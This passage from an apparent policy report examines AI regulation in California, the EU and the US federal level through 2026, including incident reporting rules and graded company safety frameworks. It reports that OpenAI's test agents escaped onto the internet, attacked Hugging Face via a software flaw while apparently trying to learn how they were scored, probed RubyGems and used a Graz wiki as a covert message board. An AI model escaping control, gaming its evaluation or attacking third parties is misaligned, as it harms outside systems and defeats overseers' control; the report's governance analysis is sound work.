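KQED reported that OpenAI had no duty to notify California. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack caused none. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this exception to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because the test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the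 exception did not apply, the state would have had to show both the deception and the increased risk.

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be made stricter by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and by covering conduct that bypasses another company's security and exposes its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the proposal but found OpenAI's account of its earlier support "a little funny".

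Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

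The accusation about internal policies is close to the idea behind SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta may have chosen those laws because he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, and SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty. Unfair competition law also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. The attorney general does not appear to have won a penalty under SB 53 itself by early December 2026.

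### California reconsiders

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on checking AI companies' work. According to Moses, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Newsom then ordered state agencies to propose stronger measures, including emergency shutdowns. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

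The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would change the principle of SB 53 by having the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order a shutdown.

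Most of these proposals would need legislation to take effect. They support Singer and colleagues' argument that a disclosure law can lead to a stronger one. However, the Hugging Face attack, which did much to change officials' minds, became public because the companies chose to reveal it, not because SB 53's reporting system required them to.

### Overriding the states

The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. A provision that would have blocked state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Moses lists California's laws among the targets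 of a Justice Department task force.

The order has limited legal force because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, overriding state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act generally takes an act of Congress. California's legislature had prepared for such an act by writing SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of California's.

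Trump's policy returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

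The Accord addresses some of Wang and colleagues' criticism of the 2023 commitments, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. But companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may have to agree with the auditors on the scope of the work without those standards. The Accord's commitments are still voluntary. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one could be sued for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI, but that would depend on what the company had told people.

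### A company drafts the law

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had written and had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill's court requirement is hard to meet in the cases that worry them, because current science makes it hard to prove a danger before it happens. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

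In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's critics had accused it in October of asking for too little regulation, and in November they accused it of asking for rules that would serve its own interests. Both complaints could be fair, since a company can support strict duties it already meets and resist powers that would slow it down. Anthropic's draft was also a more direct way of shaping the law than the legal endogeneity that Edelman described.

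The clause on state laws has become more important since October. When Anthropic circulated its draft, the laws in force or due to take effect in California and New York mostly held companies to their own frameworks. California is now considering writing its own standards, which a broad federal override could block before they take effect.

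## August 2025 to December 2026: signature, enforcement and company practice

California sued OpenAI about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The EU Code that OpenAI had signed contained more detailed rules for such an incident than California's, but in early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the company's answers to its questions.

### Who signed and who refused

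The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Many of these signatures have little effect on safety, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Pleias, a French company that builds small models, took on very few obligations by signing that chapter.

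Anthropic signed the Code and said it reflected principles the company already supported, such as transparency and accountability. Google also signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

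Meta is the largest American model developer to refuse the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published. He said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Martin Ebers had argued much the same about the third draft. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list either, although DeepSeek and Alibaba both release leading models.

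The signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Companies that refused to sign have no seat on it, so they have less say in how officials interpret the Code. Officials will probably also use the Code to judge those companies' alternatives to it.

### A year without penalties

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission also promised that if a company didn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume the company was acting in good faith and help it comply.

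According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where these were not enough.

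This was a sensible way for a new regulator to learn how the companies work. But the talks were private, so outsiders can't tell whether they led any company to change a threshold or delay a release.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. Before doing so, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

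The unit responsible for using these powers had only 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than four times as many, although the two figures may not count the same jobs.

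A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts helps the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which also names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from companies that build on other companies' models.

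### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

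The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. It also sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name these developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
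- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Code covers all three subjects in passages with links to earlier research. A company that had treated these passages as statements of good intentions now had to tell a regulator what it did about them.

If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, stricter one. The company risks a fine for not answering only if it fails to answer the second request too. The Commission can also fine a company for false or misleading answers.

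The Commission took a harder public tone in September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that by then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also received formal requests by mid-October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

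The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies".

Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk summarises it, the letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

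### Commitment 9 and the attack on Hugging Face

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code (Samwald et al.) sets deadlines for these reports. Each deadline runs from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and the signatory must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

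| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report | Does it fit the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Unlikely, because Hugging Face stopped the attack and a site for sharing models is hardly critical infrastructure |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes |
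| Death of a person | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Possibly, depending on the damage and the data involved |

The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

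The five-day deadline fits best. The five days would have started only when OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack, which was after Hugging Face had detected it.

OpenAI did report this attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The date of the report doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint and Euractiv's account can both be true if OpenAI published its post before it sent the report, or if the AI Office didn't tell Parliament about the report.

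In another incident, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed this in September. They claimed that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had not received a formal report.

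OpenAI's agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as an improvised message board. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Euractiv reported that the company had not notified the AI Office. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that it had received an incident report, and that Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen's account is somewhat more credible because it is more specific. If it is right, the report may still have been late, since OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident.

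Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and the law leaves room for that. The Act's definition concerns AI systems rather than models, and covers deaths and other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Code adds cyberattacks, which the Act does not list. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

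Suppose a signatory reports a serious cyberattack after eight days, when the Code's deadline is five. The Commission can fine the company only for infringing the Act, so it would have to show that eight days was an "undue" delay. The five-day limit would help the Commission's case, because the company had accepted it as a reasonable period. The Commission would have a weaker argument against a company that never signed, such as Meta.

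Some threshold is necessary, because a company that reports every minor escape could overwhelm officials with paperwork. But the RubyGems case shows the risk of letting the company judge first whether an incident is serious enough to report. Officials could not assess the incident until outsiders told them of it about four months later. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting of misbehaviour by its models.

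### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Several lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company for what happened during its tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this term for tests a company deliberately runs in the real world, and OpenAI's agents got there by accident.

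*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describing the Act as "product legislation". The Act's powers depend on concepts such as placing a product on the market, which suit a faulty household appliance better than an unreleased model that attacks another company. According to Gori, experts have not agreed on how far the Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

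The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This reading makes sense for safety, because a model can cause serious harm before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But the reading is harder to reconcile with the wording of Article 2 if the company never releases the model.

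The Commission may not need to win this argument. Stan identifies one of the escaped models as OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and the exclusion would be hard to invoke for Sol if a version of it was already on the EU market. The attack would also be evidence about models already on sale. If OpenAI had told the AI Office that a released model posed an acceptable risk of loss of control, and a closely related model then escaped from a test, officials could ask whether the original assessment was sound.

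Restricting or recalling a model is among the Act's strongest measures, but Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab also pointed out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggested that officials instead check whether signatories are keeping their commitments under the Code, and perhaps require a company to disconnect its models from the internet until it has solved the problem.

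### Twelve company frameworks, graded

The Commission sees the safety frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office, but everyone else has to judge companies by what they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process.

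Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The difference was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the imaginary company would score 75%. Most companies had no executive dedicated to risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The immaturity of AI research hardly excuses these failures, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. The difference was smallest in analysing risks, where even the imaginary company would score only 39%.

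All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, like pausing development. It was often unclear who could make or veto these decisions.

The study has three main limits. It grades written promises, so a company that ignores its own well-written policy still scores well, and a careful company that writes little scores badly. It mostly checks whether a commitment is present rather than whether it would work. Its criteria follow the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and others, who also co-wrote the study, so a company that rejects that framework, for example because it considers numerical risk limits premature, will lose points.

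These limits affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between companies. Even if the criteria are too strict, one can still conclude from the scores that most companies promise far less than some competitor has shown to be possible. However, the scores do not measure compliance with the Code, because a signatory may give the AI Office a fuller document than the one on its website.

### Promises to pause

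The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2025 and 2026 show how, though each company also added something.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Keeps a promise to halt development at the "critical" level until it has defined suitable safeguards, but may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Release depends on an internal body approving the safety case | Drops the promise to stop on its own whenever safeguards are not ready |
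| Thresholds | Two levels, "high" and "critical", in place of four | Adds a level for harmful manipulation, and more on models that resist human control | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
| Outside review | Outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Outside experts where Google considers it appropriate | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances |
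| The Code | Published before the Code | Does not appear to cite it | Anthropic's announcement mentions it among rules that now require frameworks |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its 2023 policy had introduced the conditional promise that the others copied. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument has some merit, but a promise to stop only when competitors also stop gives no protection in a race, when the public most needs it. OpenAI's exception for a rival's release has the same weakness, although OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change.

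Signing the Code limits how far these companies can retreat. Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory to proceed when it finds a systemic risk unacceptable, even if it has dropped a promise to pause from its public policy. To remove this condition, it would have to leave the Code. But each signatory decides what counts as unacceptable, so it can still retreat less visibly by loosening its thresholds.

Google's revision added harmful manipulation two months after the Code made it a mandatory risk. The Code may have prompted the addition, but Google was already studying manipulation, so the similarity and timing don't prove that it did.

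As enforcement approached, OpenAI explained in another document how its safety, security and transparency practices align with the Code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that describes how it meets the new legal requirements. Keeping a legal document apart from the main safety policy lets a company change the policy without redrafting its compliance paperwork, but someone who reads only the better-known document may misunderstand what the company owes to regulators.

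### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's new risk reports give outsiders a rare chance to check a company's reasoning as well as its promises. In October 2026 METR published a review of one section of one report, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026.

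METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

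Under the Code, a company must tell the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. It can legitimately argue that the model's capabilities are limited, but that argument stops working as soon as the models improve. Measure 7.2 requires companies to state the conditions under which a justification would fail, so a company relying on this argument should name the test result at which it would need a different one.

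The Code's rules on outside evaluation require outsiders to test the model but not to examine the company's conclusions. METR did examine them, and found problems that a capability test alone would probably have missed. This supports the critics who wanted the Code to require outside review of the whole risk assessment. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR material that made the company look worse. Few of its competitors have accepted a comparable public review.

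### How officials interpret the Code

Research still influences the Code even though its text has not changed since July 2025. Officials have to decide what the Code's vaguer commitments mean, and they use expert work to do so.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, what resources those people receive, and whether the company has a healthy attitude to risk. The publication record names only the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, as the author, so readers cannot compare the individual contributors with the researchers who wrote earlier work, as they could for the Code.

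The report applies the usual methods for interpreting EU legislation. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related laws, and then the purpose of the rule. It also considers two general principles of EU law, that a duty should be proportionate and that an interpretation should give the rule practical effect.

The report then compares the three measures in Commitment 8 with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this comparison and the legal analysis to list priorities for each measure and to draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds needs the most clarification.

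A checklist can make a flexible measure much more specific. Under Measure 8.1, a company should assign someone to provide assurance, such as a head of internal audit. If a checklist included the question "Can the head of internal audit report to the board without the chief executive's permission?", a company whose answer was no would know that officials might object, even though the question isn't in the Code. This would give an idea from auditing research practical force without a new draft, a consultation or a vote.

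There is a good case for using a checklist. SaferAI's results suggest that companies could improve more by copying each other on governance than in any other area, and a checklist shows them what to copy. Using one is also much quicker than reopening the Code. But companies may treat the list as complete, appoint the right people and change nothing else.

The report is not binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the Act requires. A company may therefore read Measure 8.1 differently, but it would have to defend that reading to the AI Office, which is part of the department that published the report.
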